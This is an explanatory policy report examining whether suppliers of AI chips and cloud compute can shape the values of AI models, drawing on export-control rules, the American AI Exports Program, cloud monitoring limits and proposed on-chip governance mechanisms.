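# Does control over AI hardware give control over the values and behaviour of AI systems?

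## What do "control over hardware" and "the values of an AI system" mean?

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The organisation that trains the model, its developer, finds those numbers by running arithmetic over a vast body of text, and answering each question takes more arithmetic. The processing power for this work comes from specialised chips in data centres and is usually called compute. A few companies supply most of the world's compute, and a few governments decide who they may sell it to. Many people infer that these suppliers also shape what AI systems around the world approve of, refuse and recommend. Judging that inference requires some knowledge of both the chip trade and how developers make a model.

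### From the chip to the data centre

Engineers speak of an AI stack, with chips at the bottom, then data centres, then models, and the applications that people use at the top. An AI chip is a processor that does a great many simple calculations at once, a capability that comes from the graphics processors Nvidia first sold for video games. Google also designs an AI chip, the TPU, and so do Amazon, AMD and, in China, Huawei. These five companies account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to estimates in *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. A chip designer produces a set of files. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the policy think tank IAPS, describes a design process that takes a year or longer and ends in a detailed description of the chip's physical layout, which the designer sends to a factory.

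Another company usually owns the factory. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. It held 75% of the world's contract chipmaking in the third quarter of 2026, while Samsung had 6% and China's SMIC 5%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share*. For the second quarter, TrendForce put TSMC's share at 72.5%, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), and Counterpoint put it at 73%. Both firms count chips for phones, cars and other products, so their figures understate TSMC's share of AI chips.

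Finished chips go into data centres, where the best figures are for ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, the equivalent of some 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%. These estimates are based on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and they leave out smuggled chips and the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. They are also going out of date quickly, since Epoch AI put the growth of compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year as of November 2026.

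Owning chips is different from using them. All of the five except Meta are major cloud companies, which rent out computing power to others. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and a smaller cloud company called CoreWeave, while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies mainly on Amazon and Google. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26% of the world market for all cloud services, including those unrelated to AI, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and China's Alibaba 4% each. It also gives 3% to SpaceX, which bought the developer xAI, and 2% to Anthropic, so some developers have begun to supply cloud services themselves.

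Google designs chips, owns data centres and rents them out, and also trains the Gemini models. This makes it a bad example for arguing about whether control over hardware gives control over a model's values, because Google makes decisions about Gemini's behaviour as its developer rather than as the owner of the hardware.

The last kind of supplier is the state that licenses the sales. Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sells a technology abroad or makes it available there. In October 2022, the United States barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips that matter most for AI and restricted chipmaking equipment and software, then updated the rules a year later (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). China responded with controls on raw materials for chips. The United States later tightened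 its rules for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. Official exports paused, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, at least on paper specifications. Epoch AI reported that by April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the more advanced H200 to China.

### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can govern AI through its hardware, and they credit T. Hwang with an earlier sketch of the argument in 2018. The three technical inputs to an AI model are data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model without depriving the original owner of it. Chips are physical objects, and the paper derives four useful properties from this and from how the chip industry developed.

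Large-scale training is detectable, because it often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller can refuse to supply them. They are also quantifiable, since anyone with the specifications can work out how many operations a cluster performs. An American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, relied on this when it required developers to notify the government of any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits.

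Exclusion is incomplete in practice. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close the gap with the American companies.

Sastry and colleagues list three capacities that these properties give a government: seeing who is developing and using advanced AI (visibility), influencing "which AI systems are built, when, and by whom" (allocation), and making developers comply with rules (enforcement). The first two affect which systems exist and who makes them, but don't determine how a system will answer a question about religion or taxes. Enforcement could affect those answers, because a government could in principle write a rule about political content and cut off the chips of anyone who broke it. The rule would then determine the content, and the loss of chips would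 be the penalty for breaking it. Sastry and colleagues also warn that the amount of compute is only a rough proxy even for what a model is able to do.

### Who decides what, as a model takes shape

A developer begins by designing the model's structure and choosing which text to train it on and how often to use each piece in training. Much of the text comes from the public internet, so millions of writers contribute to the result without knowing it, but the developer decides what to include, within the limits of copyright and privacy law.

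In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model then learns to predict text from that very large collection. This stage has traditionally used most of the chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If a user types a question about euthanasia, a base model may answer it, add more questions, or continue in the style of a newspaper column for or against euthanasia.

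Post-training turns this into a chat model. The developer supplies examples of good answers, has people or other models rate the model's attempts, and rewards the kinds of answer it wants more of. The company has to decide, for example, whether a good answer on euthanasia takes a side, lays out several views or declines. Raters also use their own judgement, and national law may rule out some answers. A developer can also train its model on the outputs of another company's model, a shortcut called distillation, and its model may pick up some of the other's habits. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that post-training typically took much less compute than pretraining, but developers have since put a good deal more compute into it.

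Once the finished model is in use, each conversation usually begins with written instructions that the user never sees. These may come from the developer or from an adopter, meaning a person, company or government that uses or builds on a model someone else developed. For example, a hospital can instruct the model to refer every question about euthanasia to a member of staff. Such an instruction takes a minute to write and almost no computing power to apply.

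Some adopters go further and change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download. For example, a religious charity could fine-tune such a model to answer questions about euthanasia according to the charity's doctrine.

The hospital's model, the charity's model and the base model they came from could all have run on the same Nvidia chips in the same building. A compute supplier provides the computing power at every stage, but it chooses the text, ratings or instructions only if it is also the developer or the adopter. Experiments are needed to determine how much each stage affects a model's politics.

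### Values as behaviour

In this report, a model's values are its stable tendencies to favour some things over others, as shown in what it says, does and refuses to do. The word "values" can also suggest conviction, but people disagree about whether a machine could have any, so this definition relies only on behaviour.

Under that definition, a leaning has to persist when a researcher repeats the question, rewords it or puts it in another setting. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a single answer in praise of a politician proves little. The word "evaluative" excludes ignorance and lack of skill. Writing clumsy Swahili, for example, does not express a view of the people who speak it. The definition covers actions as well as words because models now carry out tasks. If a model describes itself as fair but ranks identical job applications by the applicant's surname, the ranking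 shows a leaning that contradicts the description.

A model's behaviour varies with circumstances, so any claim about its values has to specify the conditions. The same model may lean one way in English and another in Chinese, or change its manner when an adopter gives it instructions. The claim also has to specify whether it is about the model or the larger system, since developers often surround a model with ordinary software. A filter that deletes answers on a forbidden subject changes the service but not the model's weights, so someone who downloaded the weights and ran them without the filter might see quite different answers.

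### Veto, influence and control

"Control over AI" can mean at least three things, and people often switch between them when arguing about hardware. A veto is the power to decide whether a model can exist. Influence is the power to make some behaviour more likely. Control, in the strict sense, is the power to choose a specific behaviour and make the model behave that way, for example by declining to discuss euthanasia.

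Anthropic's dependence on Amazon and Google shows that a company can control an AI developer's access to chips without controlling the values of its models. If both companies closed Anthropic's accounts, the next Claude model would arrive late or never. But if they kept the accounts open and an executive at one of them wanted Claude to speak more warmly of nuclear power, owning the chips would not let the executive bring that about, because Anthropic's staff pick the data, write the examples and set the rewards. If the executive asked Anthropic for the change, the cloud company could not easily check the result. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) concluded that cloud companies can probably tell training from everyday use and measure how much compute a job consumes, but that they could not verify what type of data went into the training without direct access to the customer's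 code and data.

The executive could threaten to close the account unless Claude behaved differently. This would use a veto to gain influence, but its success would depend on more than the chips. It would also depend on whether the supplier could specify exactly what it wanted and check that it got it, whether the customer could switch suppliers, and what the contract and the law allowed. Even if the threat worked, the customer would still do the training.

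### A test in two directions

These distinctions suggest a way to test claims about hardware by comparing how models behave. One comparison is between models that the same developer trained on different chips, as when a company moves its training from Nvidia's processors to Huawei's. The other is between models that companies in different countries trained on the same Nvidia hardware. If chip suppliers determined the values of models, the models' leanings should differ in the first comparison but differ little in the second.

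This test is harder to apply in real cases. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so two runs will rarely match word for word, and the comparison has to be between tendencies across many questions. A developer that moves to weaker chips may end up with a less capable model, whose answers change for that reason alone. When the developer changes, so do the staff, the data, the main language and often the law, and we cannot tell from a difference in behaviour alone which of these caused it. The test also cannot measure how the veto affects which models exist, because a model that nobody could get the chips to build has no behaviour to compare. That effect needs separate evidence.

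## Why might whoever supplies computing power shape what AI systems value?

American officials who want to sell AI abroad and scholars who worry about American power over technology often reason in the same way. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training and running advanced AI takes a great deal of compute.
2. A few companies and governments supply most of that compute.
3. These suppliers can withhold it or attach conditions to it.
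4. The conditions, or the customers' dependence on the supplier, affect how AI models behave.

If all four premises are true, whoever supplies compute shapes what AI systems value. The first three are about the chip trade and are mostly sound. The fourth is about models, and people who rely on it tend to argue for it much less than for the others.

In *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a detailed case for the importance of compute. She reports that the compute used to train notable models doubles about every five and a half months, but that the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a four-year-old model with one sixty-fourth of the compute. So her case holds for the most capable models of the day, but less and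 less for a model that is merely good enough. Such a model can still spread a set of values, for example as a school tutor or a government helpline.

The second premise is true, but the few suppliers are in several countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Egan lists Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Germany as other places that control an essential step. American export controls work only if these allies cooperate, as the Netherlands did in 2019 when it agreed to keep ASML's best machines out of China. The Dutch and American governments seem much less likely to agree on what a chatbot should say about abortion or gun ownership.

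The United States already withholds computing power from China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the licensing rules to foreign data centres that rent a lot of it to Chinese companies. American officials have also considered imposing political conditions on partner countries. In August 2026, *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a draft letter warning 35 countries that had signed American-led AI agreements that they could not also join China's rival framework. Such a condition affects which side a country takes, but it does not determine what models in that country will say.

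### Command, bundling and selection

The fourth premise could be true in at least three ways. Suppose an education ministry in a country that makes no AI chips wants a chatbot to tutor schoolchildren, some of whom will ask it about contraception.

The supplier might use command, selling the ministry chips or renewing its cloud contract only if the tutor gave certain answers about contraception or declined to discuss it. The ministry might also guess what the supplier wants and do it without being asked. Either way, the ministry has to need the computing power more than it dislikes what the supplier wants. Evidence of command would be found in licences, contracts and terms of service, and in cases where a supplier has enforced them.

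A supplier of computing power can influence what AI systems value without demanding anything, by bundling a model with the hardware. For example, a ministry might buy space in a data centre, and the seller might offer a finished model and a tutoring app along with it. The model's developer has already trained it to answer questions about contraception in some way, and the ministry may not have the staff or money to change that. The values come from the developer, and the chips matter only because the model came with them. How much this matters depends on how much models from different countries differ, which researchers can measure, and on how easily a buyer can replace or retrain the model.

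With selection, access to chips determines who can build AI systems. For example, a local university might want to train a tutor in the country's own language, using examples written by local teachers, but be unable to get the chips, so children use a foreign model instead. The supplier has then changed what the children hear about contraception, perhaps without knowing that the university existed. But it hasn't chosen what they hear, which depends on which foreign model the ministry picks. Showing that selection matters would require evidence that chip shortages have stopped developers from building models, and some reason to think that those models would have had different values.

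The chip itself does not alter the model's weights in any of these cases. If a developer's models kept their leanings after a move from Nvidia's processors to Huawei's, that would therefore refute only the idea that the hardware itself determines a model's values. Whether suppliers shape values through command, bundling or selection would need separate evidence for each.

### What the advocates hope to export

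The White House's *Executive Order 14320* (2025) contains the official American version of the argument. In it, President Trump called for the worldwide adoption of "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" to strengthen relations with allies and secure the country's "continued technological dominance". The order instructs the Secretary of State to encourage partner countries to adopt "pro innovation" rules that suit American AI systems, and to study foreign regulations that hinder American products. This could affect the values of models used abroad. For example, if a country dropped a law on what chatbots may tell children, the developers' own preferences would determine more of the answers. But that change would result from diplomacy, and American diplomats could ask for the same change in a country that bought no American chips.

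In a Department of Commerce (2026) press release, Under Secretary Kimmitt spoke of global AI infrastructure built on American technology, standards and values. A data centre can meet an American security standard, but the claim that it is built on American values requires some explanation of how those values would affect the answers AI systems give.

Egan's report is more careful, but its main claim is about how compute is used rather than what AI systems value. Egan argues that the nation which leads in deploying compute worldwide will have "critical leverage over the rules and norms governing its use". A leading supplier could, she writes, set acceptable use policies, security requirements and monitoring rules for its customers. A ban on using rented chips to design a biological weapon, for example, would restrict what customers do and might make their models refuse some requests, but it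 would leave most moral and political questions untouched.

She then explains why compute gives more lasting influence than the other layers of the stack. Models, she writes, can mostly be "swapped in and out with relative ease", whereas data centres cost so much that countries will rarely change supplier once they have built them. This is a good argument for hardware lock-in. But when she warns against relying on Chinese infrastructure, she also writes that nations which adopt Chinese AI "implicitly accept the value system and restrictions embedded within these technologies". Her evidence is that WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, removed a post by Australia's prime minister in 2020 and blocked his account in 2022, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 censors some subjects. WeChat is an application and R1 is a model, so neither example shows that buying Chinese chips changes the values of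 a country's AI systems.

Her first point counts against her second. If models are easy to swap, a ministry tied to a Huawei data centre for fifteen years can still replace the model next week. The lock-in would extend to values only if something tied the model to the hardware, such as a contract, a discount, or software that runs well on one company's chips and badly on another's. Egan could have argued that such ties exist, but in this passage she goes straight from the infrastructure to the value system.

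She does suggest one more direct connection, warning that a country that runs its AI on Chinese compute might be unable to detect manipulation of its systems, much as Huawei kept privileged access to the 5G networks it equipped. A data centre operator might indeed be able to alter a model or its hidden instructions without the customer's knowledge or consent. This possibility deserves to be taken seriously as a security risk, but it is still hypothetical as an account of how values spread. A customer using an open-weight model could also do a simple check by running the original weights on other machines and comparing the answers.

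Egan also points out that China has punished countries for their political positions. After the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2010, China restricted imports of Norwegian salmon, whose share of the Chinese market fell from about 90% to under 30% by 2013. The episode shows that a powerful trading partner can make a government more cautious about what it says. But China was the customer in that case, not the supplier, and its target was a government, which can be silenced by embarrassment or economic loss. For the same pressure to affect a chatbot, the government would have to get the developer to retrain it.

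### How the American AI Exports Program works

President Trump's order also set up the American AI Exports Program, which is the closest thing to an official bundling policy. Companies form a consortium and propose a package of products for one or more foreign markets. If the Department of Commerce decides the package serves the national interest, American officials will promote it to foreign governments and businesses.

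The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). An American company has to lead each consortium, and the package has to be "full-stack", which means that it covers five layers:

- hardware and related infrastructure, such as chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- data pipelines and labelling systems, which, as officials explain in the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, are the tools for collecting, cleaning and preparing data
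- AI models
- security for the models and the systems around them
- applications for a particular field, such as education, farming, law or defence

For the education ministry, this could mean that one team of sellers provides rented American servers, a tool for turning the ministry's textbooks into usable data, an AI model, protection against hackers and a tutoring app. The ministry might never own a chip, because cloud services count as hardware.

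Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). The department named the first 33 packages on 16 November 2026. By then the programme had become the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. All 33 packages had to cover the five layers. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, describes one in which Salesforce, a business software company, offers its own cloud system on American infrastructure, data management from Informatica, and a platform for AI agents that run on either Salesforce's xGen models or other companies' models. So the buyer of a single package may have a choice of several models, and these could well differ in their values.

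American commercial diplomats present the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". A package on the menu can get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of its export licences and priority referrals for federal finance, which under the White House order may include loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. The call for proposals doesn't guarantee any of these in a particular case, and it leaves foreign buyers free to choose something else. The programme therefore offers a cheaper and more convenient American bundle, which may be enough to determine what a ministry with a small budget uses.

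A consortium must be able to supply all five layers of the bundle, but the rules allow sales that include only some of them, so a buyer could in principle take the servers and run its own model on them. Stan reports that from 30 November companies could also apply for support for single deals without offering the full stack. In exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply the models in a package for its own country as a "National Champion Enterprise". For example, an Indian company could supply the model in a package for India, and the hardware might still be American.

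In its call for proposals, the International Trade Administration requires American persons or companies to own at least 51% of the business that holds the rights to a model. An open-weight model from elsewhere can qualify if a suitable American company handles its deployment, fine-tuning and support, but not if the developer is from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. The call does not cover what the models say. Officials are to consider compliance with the rules, the aims of the executive order, national security and cybersecurity, and the American standards named in the document are cybersecurity standards. None of these criteria would stop a consortium from exporting a model that criticised the American constitution.

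The rules are stricter about models than about hardware. The department presumes that a package has enough American content if 51% of the value of its hardware is American, and a package that falls short may still qualify. A consortium must disclose hardware from a Chinese supplier, but including a Chinese open-weight model disqualifies the whole package. If running on American chips were enough to give a model American values, this ban would have little to do with values, since a Chinese model would adopt American ones on an American server. The officials who wrote the rules may have been thinking mainly about security and market share, but they still treated the model's origin separately from the origin of the chips.

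The programme's effect is also unclear. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use it as a tool of economic statecraft and not merely to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If most of the deals would have happened anyway, American models will spread about as far as they would have without the programme.

### Chokepoints and digital colonialism

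Critics of American power start from the same concentration of supply, but fear the American influence that advocates hope it will bring. Many draw on Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019), who in *Weaponized Interdependence* studied networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. They argued that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. American officials searched its records for terrorist money after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Egan cites the same disconnection to argue for American leadership in AI. She notes that many people credit it with bringing Iran to the 2015 nuclear agreement,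 and calls AI "a similarly powerful lever of influence".

The chokepoint effect applies quite well to compute, since a government that can cut off a bank's messages can also cut off a laboratory's chips. The panopticon effect applies less well. A payment message includes the sender, the recipient and the amount, but Heim and colleagues found that a cloud company can't even verify what type of data a customer trained on. The company could question a public chatbot like any other user, and would catch an obvious breach of its terms that way, but perhaps not a subtle one.

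Cutting Iran off from SWIFT was meant to restrict its uranium and centrifuges, which inspectors can count, rather than to change what Iranians believed. A supplier that wanted to change a model's values would need a similarly precise demand. "Do not help anyone make a nerve agent" might qualify, but "Respect democratic values" would leave most of the control with the developer, who would decide what it meant.

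Writers on digital colonialism make a broader claim. In *Digital Colonialism*, Michael Kwet (2019) took South Africa as his main case and argued that American corporations dominate poorer countries by controlling the software, hardware and network connections that underlie digital life. He argued that whoever controls these has direct power over politics and culture as well as the economy. Kwet wrote before chatbots were widely used, but his argument extends naturally to them. Because it treats the layers together, it is strongest where one company owns several of them, as Google does with its chips, its cloud and Gemini. It applies less well to Nvidia, whose chips go to developers with very different aims in many countries.

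Kwet's argument can hold even if nobody gives orders, so it is harder to rebut than the claim that suppliers dictate content. A country that can't train its own models will use models that other people trained, mostly with other customers in mind. Its schools and offices may then adjust to those models.

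## What can a supplier of chips or cloud computing make its customers do?

A supplier that wants to control what its customers do needs to make a clear demand, check whether they comply and be able to take something away if they don't. Governments could try this through export licences and cloud companies through their contracts, and chip designers may eventually be able to build controls into the chips. So far, suppliers have mostly used these powers to decide who gets computing power and where the chips go, and there is little sign of anyone using them to decide what a model says.

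### Export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, decides which chips need an export licence and who gets one. Its rules also apply to many chips made abroad with American technology, including the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the agency tried to extend its licensing to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any country, then eased the requirement depending on where the buyer was based:

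- Companies from the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan and Germany, could buy chips without a licence if they signed a certificate. They had to promise not to pass the chips on to companies from outside this group without permission, or rent such companies enough computing power to train a very large model.
- Companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo stayed under the existing, much stricter rules.
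- Buyers everywhere else could get small quantities if the exporter notified the agency. Larger orders counted against a quota for each country, which the agency set for 2025 to 2027.

A company could get many more chips by becoming a "validated end user", a data centre operator that the American government had approved in advance. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for "universal" status, which limited where they could put their computing power, and companies from most other countries could apply for "national" status, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). In return, they had to agree to "concrete, verifiable, and robust security measures".

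The framework was written with political values in mind. It quoted a presidential memorandum's warning that misused AI could "bolster authoritarianism worldwide". But the main rules meant to prevent this covered where the chips were, how many a buyer had and who could use them. An exporter selling a few servers to an education ministry in Kenya for a school tutor would have had to notify the US government, but the ministry would not have needed approval for what the tutor told children about contraception.

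The framework would also have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The agency exempted open-weight models and put no new restrictions on using closed models over the internet, so people abroad could still have asked an American chatbot any question. Officials could have applied the threshold without knowing how a model answered, because it depended only on the amount of computation used in training.

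BIS never enforced the framework. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, that it would not do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally withdrew most of the framework, including the control on model weights, in November 2026.

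From 15 January 2026, BIS also began to consider some applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to Chinese buyers case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The buyer had to screen its own customers for unauthorised remote use, and an independent laboratory had to test every shipment. BIS also required a list of remote users connected to China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and restricted the chips to non-military uses. A Chinese developer could have met all of these conditions and still trained a chatbot to praise the Communist Party.

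### The rule on renting chips from abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent the chips that they were not allowed to buy. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For example, Singapore-based Megaspeed provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

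The new rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of this gap. It covers advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already had such customers had 90 days to get a licence.

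A rule now requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign factories to investigate who owns or controls their customers. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk that buyers would pass the chips on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

Officials listed "weaponized disinformation" among the threats when they wrote the rule, so they were thinking partly about political content. Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that social media companies use to choose posts for their users, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security. This software obviously influences what people read, so an agency that wanted to control political content through chips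 would probably not have exempted it.

American law keeps individual export licences confidential, so officials could have attached a condition about a model's answers without the public knowing. But they would have had trouble enforcing such a condition with the information these rules provide, which mostly covers who the customers are, who owns them, and how many chips they use and where.

### What a cloud company can learn from a customer's workload

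Cloud companies are closer to the models than licensing officials are, since the training happens on their machines. Heim and colleagues conclude that such a company can probably measure how much computing a job uses, and tell training from everyday use, from records it already keeps. It records how many chips the customer rented, of what type and for how long, for billing. It also measures electricity use and the traffic between machines to keep the data centre working properly.

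From these records, the company can estimate the size of a job. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 100 days, each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the customer uses 40% of that capacity. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the total is:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in the Diffusion framework. The customer may have split the computing among several jobs, so the total is an upper limit on the computing used for any one model.

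Training also produces a different pattern of activity from everyday use. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet, while a chatbot in use constantly exchanges data with the outside world. Heim and colleagues describe a test in which software trained on records from over 3,000 jobs was 95% accurate at identifying which of ten model designs an AI job used. But researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than in a commercial data centre. An error rate of 5% may also be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

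The company could not learn the model's values from any of this. Suppose two developers train models of the same design on the same amount of text, but one rewards answers that favour nuclear power and the other rewards answers that oppose it. The chips would multiply and add different numbers, but they would do the same amount of work in the same pattern, so the electricity use, network traffic and bill could be practically identical.

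To find the difference, the company would have to read the training data or question the finished model. Cloud companies generally promise not to look at customers' data without permission, except to keep their systems running or to comply with the law. They can question a public chatbot, but perhaps not a model that a hospital or ministry uses internally.

### Cutting off a customer

Cloud companies often close accounts, which is technically very easy. Acting against one particular model is much harder. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a company could not do this without seeing the customer's code or data, because it would not know which of the customer's jobs was running the model.

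Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli military unit shows how a supplier can withdraw services because of how a customer uses them. In August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms of service forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the company had not looked at the customer's content during its review and had relied on its own business records. Those records, which included the ministry's storage use in the Netherlands and its use of AI services, supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account.

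Microsoft therefore enforced a rule about what a customer did with its services, but only after journalists had reported what the storage was for. The *Guardian* also reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere before the cut-off. Microsoft could withdraw its services, but it could not make the unit stop the surveillance. The case also did not involve the values of an AI model.

Amazon came closer to controlling content in January 2021, when it suspended the account of Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. Amazon said after the attack on the US Capitol that Parler had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the account. Amazon could check compliance because the posts were public, and its demand was fairly specific. Parler went offline but returned the next month with another hosting company.

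A cloud company could treat a public chatbot the same way. It could ask the chatbot how to make a bomb, for example, and suspend the developer's account if it got a useful answer. The threat might be more effective than it was against Parler, since the developer of a leading model needs far more computing power than a social network and would struggle to find it elsewhere at short notice. But if the cloud company carried out the threat, it would lose one of its largest customers. There seems to be no public case of a cloud company cutting off an AI developer because of its model's moral or political answers.

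### American companies in other countries' data centres

A government can also try to use its country's cloud companies to enforce its rules abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far the American government's power might extend this way, using a study of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, some of them still at the planning stage.

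The team searched for projects in 193 countries, starting with an AI search tool, and found some in 123 of them. They reviewed the information by hand and recorded which company operated each project, where they could find out. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. Since few projects publish how many chips they use, the team treated the amount invested, $360 billion in total, as a rough measure of computing power.

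| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company in another country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operated fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these accounted for almost half of the investment because they tended to be the big ones. Among projects with a known operator, the American share of investment was about 75%. The paper puts the share of all foreign operators at 53%, but this seems to count Chinese companies' data centres in China as foreign. Without those, the figure would be about 49%.

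Dependence on American technology was greater still. American companies operated, owned, funded or supplied hardware to projects that accounted for 68% of total investment and 93% of investment in AI projects. An American company had designed the graphics processors in every AI project where the team could identify them.

Richardson and colleagues combined their results with an estimate that 54% of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States. They added 48% of the remaining 46% and estimated that the American government could claim some legal authority over about 76% of the world's computing power. This figure is very rough because the 54% comes from a count of the largest data centres, investment is an imperfect measure of computing power, and the team had little information on data centres in China.

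A legal claim of this kind can still be useful to a government. The United States and China have laws that can force their companies to hand over data stored abroad. In principle, American officials could also order American operators to keep records on their customers or close certain accounts, including in data centres whose chips were sold years ago. If the officials obtained a customer's training data, they could learn much more about its model than a cloud company can from electricity use and network traffic.

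But Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim is not the same as control. The host country may make a conflicting claim, and the outcome depends on enforcement, international agreements and whether the company cooperates. They also found over $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa.

Suppose the Kenyan ministry's tutor ran in a Microsoft data centre. American officials might be able to order Microsoft to hand over the pupils' conversations or to stop hosting the tutor. But they would still need the ministry or the model's developer to change the tutor's answers about contraception.

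### Controls built into the chips

Some researchers have proposed chips that could report on their own use or stop working on command. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the published work on 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rated how close each was to being usable. These are the ratings for five of them:

| Measure | What it would do | Readiness in April 2026 |
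|---|---|---|
| Workload classification | Distinguish AI training from other computing | Usable now with cooperative customers, but needs more engineering to catch customers who disguise their work |
| Location check | Show roughly where a chip is | Possible soon in software, but a version that strongly resists tampering needs research |
| On-chip metering | Count the operations that a chip performs | Needs research and development |
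| Remote disabling | Slow or stop a chip if its permission runs out | Needs research and development, and may be politically unacceptable |
| Proof of training | Show that a model came from a particular training process | Needs research and development |

In a location check, a server in a known place would send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replied to a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore, so it could not be in Beijing. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining such a system would cost under $1 million over several years.

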